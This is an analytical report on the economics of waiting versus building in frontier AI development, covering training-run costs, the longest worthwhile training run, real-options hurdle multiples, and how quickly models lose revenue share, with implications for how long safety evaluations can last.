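# When waiting beats building, and what that implies for leads in the frontier AI race

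## What does it mean to wait instead of building?

A company that wants an AI model as good as today's best can build it now, or wait a year and pay much less for the same ability, because by then chips will do more per dollar and researchers will have found more efficient ways to train. As an invented example, the model might cost $1 billion today and $300 million next year. But a company that waits has no such model to use or sell during that year, and by the time it has one, the best developers will have better models.

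Economists call spending irreversible when the spender cannot recover it if the project turns out badly, and they have a well-developed theory of when to delay such spending. In AI, the decision to delay also matters to people who will never train a model. Developers test powerful new models for dangerous abilities, and how long they can test depends partly on how soon someone else will have a model with the same abilities.

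In this report, the frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, and the public frontier includes only released models. The leader is the first developer to reach a given capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later. Compute means both the computing operations used to train or run a model and the hardware that performs them.

### What a frontier training run consumes

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the model learns to compress the information in text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In this second stage, it learns to write code, solve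 science problems and behave like an assistant.

Both stages occupy thousands of specialised chips at once. The public evidence is fairly good for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Round values inside those ranges (70,000 chips, 120 days, $2) give a cost of about $400 million, which is meant only to illustrate the order of magnitude.

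That cost also covers only the training run that worked. Before it, a developer pays for smaller-scale experiments, machine-generated training data, and whole models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The share was about 23 percent for MiniMax and about 12 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

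A follower that waits can benefit from other people's discoveries as well as cheaper computing. It can see what worked for the leader and skip much of the search, so it should be able to put more of its money into final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

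AI developers spend money on staff, energy and data as well as chips. For a handful of older models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Epoch AI found that chips, servers and networking made up 47 to 67 percent of development cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. Company accounts from 2025 give a rough check, though they cover all expenses, not just those for one model. By Epoch AI's tally, Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of that year, including $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data, according to Epoch AI, partly on the practice environments that reinforcement learning needs.

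### What a developer could get back

Imagine that a developer abandons such a project halfway. Some of what it bought still has a use.

| Spending | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Resale, rental to others, use on another model | Value that drains away as newer chips arrive |
| Building and power connection | A site that another tenant can take over | Fittings for one generation of hardware |
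| Land | Most of its price | Little |
| Electricity and chip time already used | Nothing | All of it |
| Data | Reuse in later models | Its edge, once rivals have similar data |
| Staff | Their skill, while they stay | Wages already paid |
| Failed experiments | Knowledge of what does not work | The chip time |

Chips are the largest cost, and how long they stay useful is disputed. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In Epoch AI's model of such a facility, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

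Sceptics expect AI chips to have short useful lives. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from a technology policy centre at Princeton, points out that once the power and cooling for an old chip cost more than its output can earn, the chip has almost no resale value, whatever its value in the owner's accounts. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro were more optimistic, arguing in a note reported by Fortune (2025) that better software improves old chips too and that demand for running finished models keeps them busy. Chip rents then moved in the optimists' favour. Observers had assumed rents would fall steeply, but a shortage brought them back up, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis. SpaceX even rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors in AI, according to Epoch AI.

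This doesn't refute the sceptics, but it shows that the resale value of chips depends on overall demand for AI. If a developer's project fails during a boom for reasons specific to that developer, it can rent its chips to another company and lose little. But if the project fails because customers have stopped paying for AI, the developer will need the money more and recover less, because everyone else will be selling chips too.

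Renting does not remove the problem, since a long contract can commit a company as firmly as a purchase. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's 2026 share prospectus disclosed at least $475 billion in future cloud commitments, much of which it owes no matter how little its customers use. Anthropic signed because, according to the prospectus, its ability to develop frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

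Lenders have put a rough price on the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors lent $34.5 billion to buy racks of chips that Anthropic leases for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such support and is repaid last. Its lenders depend on Anthropic's payments and the racks' resale value, and they charge 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt.

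Sites hold their value better, because plots with a large power connection, permits and a construction team ready to start are scarce, and the next tenant will want them for the same reasons the last one did.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

People say that AI is getting cheaper, and also that it is getting more expensive. Both are true, of different things.

The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls over time, while the cost of staying at the frontier rises. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Heim and Pilz in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs rose steeply from 2016 onwards,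 and company spending has kept climbing since. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Heim and Pilz attribute both trends to better chips and methods. These have an access effect, because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, because a developer with the same budget can reach a higher level. Leading developers use the gain to improve performance. They also increase their budgets, since better models have more uses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the result across the industry, where use is growing faster than unit costs are falling.

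The simplest version of the model assumes that every developer gets the same efficiency gains and keeps its budget constant. In practice, leaders raise their budgets faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. But they sometimes publish their weights, which closes it immediately.

Waiting saves a company money if it only wants to match today's best ability, because the cost of reaching that level falls over time. It doesn't help a company that wants to be at the frontier, which will probably cost more to reach next year than this year.

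### Leads, gaps and effective compute

A follower's distance behind the leader can be measured in capability or in time. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on a common scale at one date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for combining many tests into such a scale, so that two models can have comparable scores even if no test was run on both. The lead is the time between the leader reaching a given capability and the follower reaching it, usually measured in months.

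A gap in points is not enough to determine a lead in time. Suppose the leader scores 150 points today and the follower scores 140. If the leader has been gaining one point a month, it passed 140 ten months ago, so its lead at that level is ten months. If it has been gaining two points a month, its lead is only five months, even though the gap is still 10 points. Both figures are leads at 140, a level both developers have reached. The lead at 150 is not yet known because it depends on how fast the follower improves from here, and rates of progress can change. On Epoch AI's capability index, for example, top scores began to rise markedly faster in the spring of 2024.

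Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data used with it. If a new method halves the operations needed to reach a given level of ability, a developer with 1,000 units of compute has 2,000 units of effective compute, measured against the old method. But according to Epoch AI's account of software progress, some improvements save far more on large training runs than on small ones, so a follower with modest hardware may not get the full saving that a leader does.

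### Building, training and releasing

"Waiting" can mean holding back at any of three points, and the consequences differ.

A developer can delay building data centres. This decision comes earliest and commits the developer for the longest time. For example, the initial lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites intended for Anthropic, runs for ten years. A follower can also let others build and rent capacity later, if any is available.

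A developer can put off training a model even when it has the chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed this kind of delay for safety reasons. In Kaplan's summary, developers would adopt common limits on capability and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Construction could continue in the meantime, and the chips could run existing models for customers. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer was keeping its commitment, which is one reason to want figures like those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how the company divides its compute.

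Finally, a developer can train a model and not release it. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Governments can also force a delay after a model is released. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department demanded licences before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

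Delaying construction or training saves money, but delaying release saves almost none because the developer has already paid for the model. Delaying release also gives up revenue, though it may slow down followers, who learn by studying released models and training on their output.

### Who might wait, and why it matters for testing

A second-tier company is the obvious candidate for waiting. It cannot match the leaders' budgets, and it may do well enough by selling last year's level of AI capability at a low price.

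A state can also wait, though it is a less obvious example. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace and should instead aim to control how and where models run. Waiting leaves a government dependent on those who build, and since June 2026 this drawback has no longer been hypothetical.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that anyone with the hardware can run them. The Chinese company Moonshot announced one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. An open-weight model can attract users even if it trails the frontier, because no foreign ministry or supplier can switch it off.

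Kimi K3 also shows what is at stake for safety. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether it behaves as its developer intends. The developer or a government uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government institutes published a joint assessment, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment came out four days before the deadline for the weights, which nobody can recall once they are public.

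A leader that keeps its model closed has more time to test it, but not unlimited time. Its evaluation window lasts until a rival has the same capability. Heim and Pilz describe a similar "critical period" after the leader discovers a harmful capability, in which governments and defenders can prepare before it spreads. Both periods grow longer if followers find it worthwhile to wait, and shrink if followers rush or if catching up becomes very cheap. If they shrink, the leader's tests will have covered only its own model.

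## When does starting later mean finishing sooner?

Even if cost doesn't matter, a developer can sometimes finish a computation sooner by waiting to start it. Machines get faster every year, so if the job is long enough, a fast machine bought later will finish before a slow one bought today.

### The arithmetic of slacking

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out how long a computation must be for starting later to mean finishing sooner. The paper, by astronomers at the University of Arizona, is partly a joke, but its main derivation is sound.

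They imagine a researcher with a fixed budget who buys one computer and runs one calculation on it. The computing power that this budget buys doubles every d months. Let W be the number of months the calculation would take on a machine bought today. After waiting t months, the researcher can buy a machine 2^(t/d) times as fast, so the calculation ends

t + W × 2^(−t/d)

months from now.

A short wait of t months cuts the computing time by roughly t × W × (ln 2)/d, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The saving exceeds the t months spent waiting only if W is greater than d/ln 2. The astronomers took d to be 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, which puts the threshold at 26 months. A calculation shorter than that finishes soonest if it starts today.

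A calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machines finishes soonest if it starts when the machines for sale can run it in 26 months. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months today should start after one year. It then runs for 26 months and ends after 38 months, about three months earlier than if it had started at once. Even in this example, which was chosen to favor waiting, the researcher finishes only 8 percent sooner but uses the computer for 37 percent less time.

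### The longest training run worth starting

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) applied the same reasoning to AI. They reversed the problem by fixing the date training must end and asking how much computing a developer can do before then. They assumed that the developer has a set budget, buys its chips on the day training starts and keeps them until the end.

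Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g a year. (A g of 0.69 means that it doubles each year, and a g of 1.38 means that it grows almost fourfold.) A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, on chips that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than the chips on sale at the deadline. The total computing per dollar is therefore proportional to

L × e^(−gL).

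If the developer postpones the start by a short time s, it loses a share s/L of the run, but every remaining hour becomes more productive by a share g × s. Postponing is worthwhile as long as L is greater than 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years.

If a run lasts longer than 1/g, a competitor with the same money can start later and finish the same work sooner. This is the same as the astronomers' threshold, because doubling every d years means growing at a rate g = (ln 2)/d.

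The value of g depends on whether it includes only better chips, or also better training methods and any growth in the developer's budget. Sevilla and colleagues put the rates at 0.28 a year for chips, 0.54 for methods and 1.03 for budgets, and combined them in several ways.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
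| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips, methods and budget, with no chips added | 6.5 months |

These are the corrected values. Epoch AI originally gave 2.5 months for the last case because of an error in the budget term, and that figure still appears in the article's conclusion.

In the budget rows, waiting for more money makes sense only if the money has to be spent all at once. A developer that can add chips to a run already under way can start with what it has and buy more as funds arrive. When chips and budgets are the only things improving, this brings the limit all the way back to 3.6 years. It doesn't bring it all the way back when methods improve too, because Sevilla and colleagues assume that a developer settles on its methods when training starts.

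Emberson and Edelman (2025) updated the inputs for Epoch AI in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*. They left out budgets, arguing that developers can add new chips midway through a run with some engineering effort. They kept the scenario in which chips and methods improve, which had earlier given a limit of about 15 months. The earlier estimate had methods improving by a factor of about 1.7 a year, based on research on image recognition. The update used a factor of 3 a year for methods and 1.35 for chips, which cut the limit to 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

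Most of that interval comes from uncertainty about methods, where the plausible range is 2 to 6 times a year. The rate may also have changed since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the prediction errors of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs also reduce prediction errors, so the faster fall doesn't by itself show that g has risen. If g has risen, the longest worthwhile run is now shorter.

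### A long run and a short run

The table below applies the astronomers' formula to two training runs, with g set at 1.38 a year, close to Epoch AI's combined rate. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI. Each run uses the chips and methods available on the day it starts, and the chip budget stays the same.

| Delay before starting | 12-month run ends after | 3-month run ends after | Machine time needed, compared with starting now |
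|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 3.0 months | 100% |
| 2.8 months | 11.5 months | 5.0 months | 72% |
| 6 months | 12.0 months | 7.5 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 15.0 months | 12.8 months | 25% |

The 12-month run exceeds the limit of 8.7 months at this rate, so a competitor that waits 2.8 months can finish first, though only by about two weeks. A competitor that waits six months finishes at the same time as the developer that started immediately, but uses half the machine time.

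Nobody can beat the three-month run by waiting. For that to be possible, efficiency would have to grow more than 50-fold a year.

### Do developers plan this way?

In 2023, a student working with Epoch AI researchers compared 95 past training runs with the model's limits on how long a run can last before starting later would mean finishing sooner. The longest run had lasted six months, which was within most of the limits that applied at the time. This is weak support for the model, because many other theories would also predict runs shorter than a year.

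The details fit badly with the idea that developers time their runs to get better chips. Developers doing so would train on new chips, but the average run in the sample used a chip that had been on the market for two and a half years, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. If developers were trading run length against chip quality, longer runs would also tend to use worse chips, but they didn't. Members of the open-source research group EleutherAI said they could not predict progress well enough to plan around it. Since new chips arrive only every year or two, a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually get the same chips.

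Developers have good reasons to avoid the newest chips. Arcee, a small American developer, trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips when they were brand new. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the team expected frequent hardware failures and built its system to recover from them quickly. Early versions of a standard software package did not fully support the chips and later versions ran more slowly on them, so the team had to search for a release that worked. The waiting model overstates the benefit of waiting because it treats a better chip as a pure gain from the day it goes on sale.

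Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh how much an AI model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late, but it still expects a limit of about a year on training runs to hold. That seems right, because a developer in a hurry will choose a shorter run than one that wants only the most computing per dollar. A model that assumes developers want only the most computing per dollar can therefore give a sensible upper limit even if they don't decide that way.

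In a more ambitious defence, Sevilla and colleagues argued that developers don't need to optimise anything, because whichever developer's run happens to be closest to the best length will produce the model with the most computing behind it. That argument depends on a heavy penalty for bad timing, and their own formula doesn't produce one. When the best length is 8.7 months, a three-month run still gets 66 percent of the maximum computing per dollar, and a five-month run gets 88 percent. A developer with twice as many chips will easily beat a better-timed competitor.

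The model also assumes that developers buy their chips. If they could rent any number for any period, the best plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on an enormous cluster. Sevilla and colleagues mention this case but do not pursue it, since they are interested in the largest runs. A single run can use only so many chips efficiently, and a developer that needs a large share of the world's supply can't count on it being available for one week.

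### Changing methods midway

A developer that started early can pause its training run, save the weights, and continue with better chips or a better technique, so it isn't necessarily stuck with old methods.

Something like this happened in genetics. In 1998 the publicly funded Human Genome Project had been going for eight years and had about five more to go when Craig Venter started a company to do the job in about two years with newer technology. On the simple model, the late starter should have won. But the public project changed its plans and sped up, and both finished a first draft at about the same time.

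AI developers can also improve a model without starting over. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and GPT-5, so its progress for 18 months came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A competitor that had waited for those methods would have gained a much smaller advantage than the model of waiting predicts, because OpenAI could apply them to its existing base.

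Some improvements can't be added this way, since a new basic architecture or much better pretraining data usually means pretraining again. In the extreme case where a developer can adopt every new method on the day it appears and only the chips stay fixed, the longest worthwhile run is about 17 months at Epoch AI's 2025 rates, twice the usual figure. (The formula is ln(1 + a/h)/a, where a is the growth rate for methods and h the rate for chips.) This is shorter than the limit of over three years that applies when only chips improve, because the early months, run with poor methods, contribute so little that a developer loses almost nothing by skipping them.

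This objection weakens the case for waiting. The limit for a developer that adopts some improvements midway is probably between 9 and 17 months.

### How long do frontier runs last?

The evidence is thin. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open model releases and found that only two disclosed enough about development time to meet a standard transparency criterion.

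Among older frontier models, GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days. Smaller models finish faster. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion weights took 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of further training on 1,024 chips, at a cost of about $2.75 million. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an even smaller project, in which pretraining took 23 days.

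The best guide to training times for the frontier models of 2026 is a trend measured by Epoch AI. Across 38 models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release, it found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, frontier runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, although the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies that a run ending in late 2026 would last seven or eight months. This extrapolation may be too high if developers have chosen to use more chips for less time. A fair guess is that frontier runs now last between three and eight months.

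At those lengths, a developer that waits will not finish sooner. Even much faster progress would hardly change this. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit would fall to 5.7 months, and a well-timed delay would make an eight-month run finish about eleven days sooner.

The final run is only part of the job. Months of experiments can come before it, as Denain and Wu point out, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. But a longer project doesn't necessarily favor waiting. Tests, construction and negotiations with suppliers don't get four times faster each year, so they add the same number of months whether a developer waits or not. Experiments do get faster, so a developer that had to do a year of them from scratch might gain a little time by waiting, and a follower that can copy the results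 might gain more.

Not every developer can wait for better methods, because g depends on developers who keep running experiments and training models. A follower can treat this progress as given, but a leader that stopped work would be waiting partly for progress it would have made itself.

If research continues during a pause in training, the pause may delay the finished model by less than its own length. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. If the run would have taken four months, and training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year during a six-week pause, the developer needs about 12 percent less computing for the same result. It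 then finishes around four weeks late instead of six.

A longer delay can save money even when it makes the project finish later. Suppose a four-month run costs $400 million, roughly the illustrative figure for GPT-4.5. If the developer waits a year, at a g of 1.38, the same result takes one month and costs about $100 million. The developer saves $300 million but finishes nine months later. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the model would have earned in those nine months and how likely the project was to fail, so judging it requires a theory of investment.

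## How much is the option to wait worth when costs are falling?

Suppose a government is considering a canal through Everglades National Park, and the benefits slightly exceed the costs, including the lost parkland. It may still be right to wait, because the government can build later if the case for the canal gets stronger, but it can't restore the park if it builds and the case gets weaker. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) uses this example and calculates how much better than break-even such a project has to be to justify building now.

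A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an irreversible investment later. A developer with the money for a training run has one, and starting the run uses it up, so the run has to be worth more than it costs to justify starting now. The hurdle multiple is the minimum ratio of a project's value to its cost at which building now beats waiting.

The reason to delay the canal is uncertainty. A follower in AI has a second reason to wait, because the cost of matching today's models is falling. That would be a reason to wait even if the future were certain.

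### One investor and an uncertain project

In McDonald and Siegel's model, an investor can pay a fixed cost I at any time to build a project worth V, the present value of all its future profits. V rises and falls unpredictably, with volatility σ (roughly, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change). The investor has no rivals, and the opportunity never expires.

The best plan is to choose a threshold, V*, and build when V first reaches it. A higher threshold brings a larger profit, V* − I, but a longer wait, and perhaps an endless one. In this model, the right to receive one dollar on the day V reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^β today, where β is a number greater than one. The option is therefore worth

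(V* − I) × (V/V*)^β,

and the threshold that makes this as large as possible is

V* = I × β/(β − 1).

The hurdle multiple is β/(β − 1), so the remaining task is to find β. An unused option pays its owner nothing, so its value has to grow at the interest rate r on average, or nobody would want to hold it. If V grows at an average rate of a, then V^β grows at an average rate of aβ + ½σ²β(β − 1). Setting this equal to r gives an equation whose positive solution is β:

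½σ²β(β − 1) + aβ = r.

In a well-known example from Dixit and Pindyck's standard textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the interest rate is 4 percent and the finished project pays out 4 percent of its value each year, so its value has no trend and a is zero. At 20 percent volatility, β(β − 1) must equal 2, so β and the hurdle multiple are both 2. At 40 percent volatility, β falls to about 1.37 and the multiple rises to about 3.7.

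Volatility makes waiting more valuable. An investor who waits gains more from a large rise in V than from a small one, but loses no more from a large fall than from a small one because it doesn't build after either.

McDonald and Siegel (1986) reported that, under reasonable assumptions, it is optimal to wait until benefits are twice the costs, so a multiple of 2 was not an extreme choice. But an investor who ignores the rule may lose little. With 20 percent volatility, a project that costs $100 million and is worth $150 million yields $50 million if the investor builds now, while the option to wait is worth about $56 million.

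The multiple is also much lower for a project that is losing value, because there is little to gain from waiting for good news while the project shrinks. With an interest rate of 2 percent and a volatility of about 14 percent, McDonald and Siegel's multiple is 2 for a project with no trend, 1.2 for one that loses 5 percent a year on average, and 1.04 for one that loses 25 percent.

### Sudden changes

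One case McDonald and Siegel had in mind, the "unprotected innovator," resembles an AI developer. This innovator has a new product that others can copy after a lag. While the innovator waits, someone else may launch a better or cheaper version and suddenly make the product worthless. In the model, a constant risk of this kind has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so it lowers the hurdle. A risk of 25 percent a year reduces the multiple in the textbook example from 2 to about 1.3.

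Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Investing in Artificial Intelligence*, applied a real options model with sudden jumps in progress to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In this model, which first circulated in 2022, a single actor decides how much to spend on inventing AGI and for how long, knowing that breakthroughs and backlashes may interrupt steady progress. The best amount of time and money depends on the average size and frequency of these jumps. Naudé and colleagues concluded that inventing AGI may be too expensive and too slow for most private entrepreneurs.

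That is compatible with what has happened since, because only a few companies are trying, and they spend billions of dollars a year on compute. But a model of one actor pursuing one invention leaves out an important reason those companies didn't wait, which is that they can sell every model they make along the way. The decision would be much harder for a company that earned nothing until it reached AGI.

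### Falling costs with no uncertainty at all

Removing uncertainty does not restore the simple rule of building whatever is worth more than it costs. Suppose that the cost of matching a given model falls at a continuous rate c, the catch-up rate, and that a developer with such a model would earn a constant profit of π a year. (A c of 1.1 means that the cost falls threefold each year.)

By waiting a little longer, the developer loses profit at a rate of π. It saves interest on the money it hasn't spent, at a rate of r × I, and the price it will eventually pay drops at a rate of c × I. The developer should wait while the savings are larger than the lost profit, and build once

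π = (r + c) × I.

If r is 0.1 and c is 1.1, each year the model has to earn 1.2 times what it cost, which means it must pay for itself in ten months. If efficiency grows almost fourfold a year, the illustrative $400 million run from earlier would have to earn about $590 million a year to justify starting immediately.

A constant profit of π a year is worth π/r, so the hurdle multiple is (r + c)/r. With the same values of r and c, the multiple is 12, compared with 1 if the cost weren't falling.

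The multiple of 12 determines only whether a developer should wait, and the benefit of waiting may be tiny. The next table is an original calculation for a model that costs $1 billion today, using the same r and c, with net gains in today's money.

| Value of future profits | Best delay | Net gain from building now | Net gain after the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 20 months | $1.00 billion | $1.56 billion |
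| $4 billion | 12 months | $3.00 billion | $3.32 billion |
| $11 billion | 1 month | $10.00 billion | $10.00 billion |
| $12 billion or more | None | $11 billion or more | No benefit from delay |

In the third row, the best delay adds about $4 million to a gain of $10 billion, too little to affect a sensible developer's decision. The gain from waiting is large only for projects that are not very profitable. So falling costs should influence a second-tier developer with modest expected sales far more than a company with hundreds of millions of customers ready to use the models it trains.

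### What if the model loses value too?

The assumption of constant profit is hard to believe, because a model that matches today's best will earn less and less as better models appear. Suppose the profit available from a fixed capability shrinks at a rate of δ a year. It shrinks whether or not the developer has built the model, since customers' alternatives improve either way.

The build rule stays the same, since the developer is still comparing the profit it loses by waiting with the money it saves. But a shrinking profit is worth only π/(r + δ) in total, so the hurdle multiple becomes

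(r + c)/(r + δ).

McDonald and Siegel's rule for projects whose value and cost both change gives the same expression if uncertainty is zero.

When c is larger than δ, the cost falls faster than the value, so a model that isn't worth building today may be worth building later. When δ is larger than c, the ratio of value to cost falls over time and waiting never helps. A developer should then build immediately if the model is worth more than it costs, and otherwise never build it. A developer shouldn't build at a loss in this case, even though the formula gives a multiple below one.

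For example, suppose a model costs $1 billion and is worth $1.5 billion, with c = 1.1 and δ = 3.2. After six months, the cost has fallen to about $580 million, but the value has fallen to about $300 million. The project stops being profitable after roughly ten weeks of waiting.

### How quickly models lose their customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives a central estimate for AI models of δ = 3.2 a year, which would be extraordinarily high for most kinds of capital. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every major company and switch between them by changing one line of text.

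Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of the site. They calculated the revenue of each version of each model by multiplying the amount of text it processed by the developer's posted prices, then divided that by the revenue of all paid versions. They counted a version as frontier if it was in the most capable tenth of those available when it launched. To separate decline from the launch itself, they started measuring in each version's fifth week of sales.

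The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks, and after a year it kept about 4 percent of its original share. Zhang and colleagues report this rate as a fall of 3.2 log points a year. A fall of one log point divides a quantity by about 2.7, so a fall of 3.2 divides it by about 25.

Zhang and colleagues chose 3.2 as a central value rather than taking it from a single regression. Tracking each version against its own earlier share gives 3.4 to 3.6 log points a year, and the median path between the fourth and fifty-second weeks gives 2.6. Versions still on sale after a year give 2.4 to 2.5, which is too low as a general estimate because developers had already withdrawn some of the versions that declined fastest. It is best to treat 3.2 as a reasonable judgement within a range of 2.4 to 3.6.

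An AI model loses value because customers leave when something better becomes available. Its weights don't deteriorate, so a model from 2024 answers questions as well today as it did at launch, and its price rarely changes. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with one supplier.

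Zhang and colleagues also tested an explanation for how fast old versions lose share. In their model of demand, the speed depends on how much customers care about capability and how fast the alternatives improve. Across twelve kinds of use, the predicted rates matched the measured ones well on average. A frontier version's share of use halves in nine weeks in programming, where customers care a great deal about capability, and in about seven months in role-play.

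The model predicted a decline for translation, but the data showed none over the first year, apparently because customers were still adopting each version for much of that time. A follower may therefore have a much better reason to wait if it wants to sell translation than if it wants to sell coding help.

### Setting the two rates against each other

Estimates of the catch-up rate vary widely depending on what they count, so the table below uses a low, a middle and a high value. The multiples are this report's own calculations from the formula (r + c)/(r + δ), with r = 0.1, and not results from Zhang and colleagues. The first column of multiples uses their headline rate. The other two use the decline in a version's dollar revenue, which is slower because the whole market is growing.

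| Cost of matching a model falls by | Share of revenue (δ = 3.2) | Dollars, if the market grows like large developers' revenue (δ = 1.1 to 1.5) | Dollars, if it grows like OpenRouter's (δ = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 0.4 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 6 |
| 16 times a year | 0.9 | 1.8 to 2.4 | 15 |
| 60 times a year | 1.3 | 2.6 to 3.5 | 22 |

At the headline rate, the model's value shrinks about 25-fold a year, and waiting helps only if the cost shrinks faster than that. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile if costs fall 60-fold a year, but not if they fall 3-fold or 16-fold. The 16-fold result is uncertain, because the tipping point lies anywhere between 11-fold and 37-fold over Zhang and colleagues' full range for δ.

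Even with costs falling 60-fold, the best delays are short. For a project that would only break even today, the best delay is about three months, and the option to wait is worth about nine cents per dollar of today's cost. For a project worth 1.2 times its cost today, the best delay is about three weeks, with almost no extra gain.

Uncertainty hardly changes this. With the headline δ and a volatility of 40 percent in the ratio of value to cost, McDonald and Siegel's full formula gives multiples of 1.04, 1.11 and 1.36 for the three catch-up rates. The same volatility gave 3.7 in the textbook example. When a model loses most of its value in a few months, a developer loses more by waiting for information than it gains from having it.

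The bigger problem is that a version's share can fall without its revenue falling much. Over a typical frontier version's first year, OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold. Among frontier versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median one earned only 8 percent less than it had after its first few weeks. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If the market had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

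Zhang and colleagues had good reason to use shares, because they wanted a depreciation rate for national accounts, which treat growth that lifts every version alike separately. But a developer choosing when to build should care about dollars, because waiting lets it enter a larger market. The middle column of multiples therefore seems the best guide for an ordinary developer. On those figures, a 3-fold catch-up rate still gives no reason to wait, while a 16-fold rate gives a fairly strong one. A developer that doubts the market will keep growing so quickly should use the first column instead.

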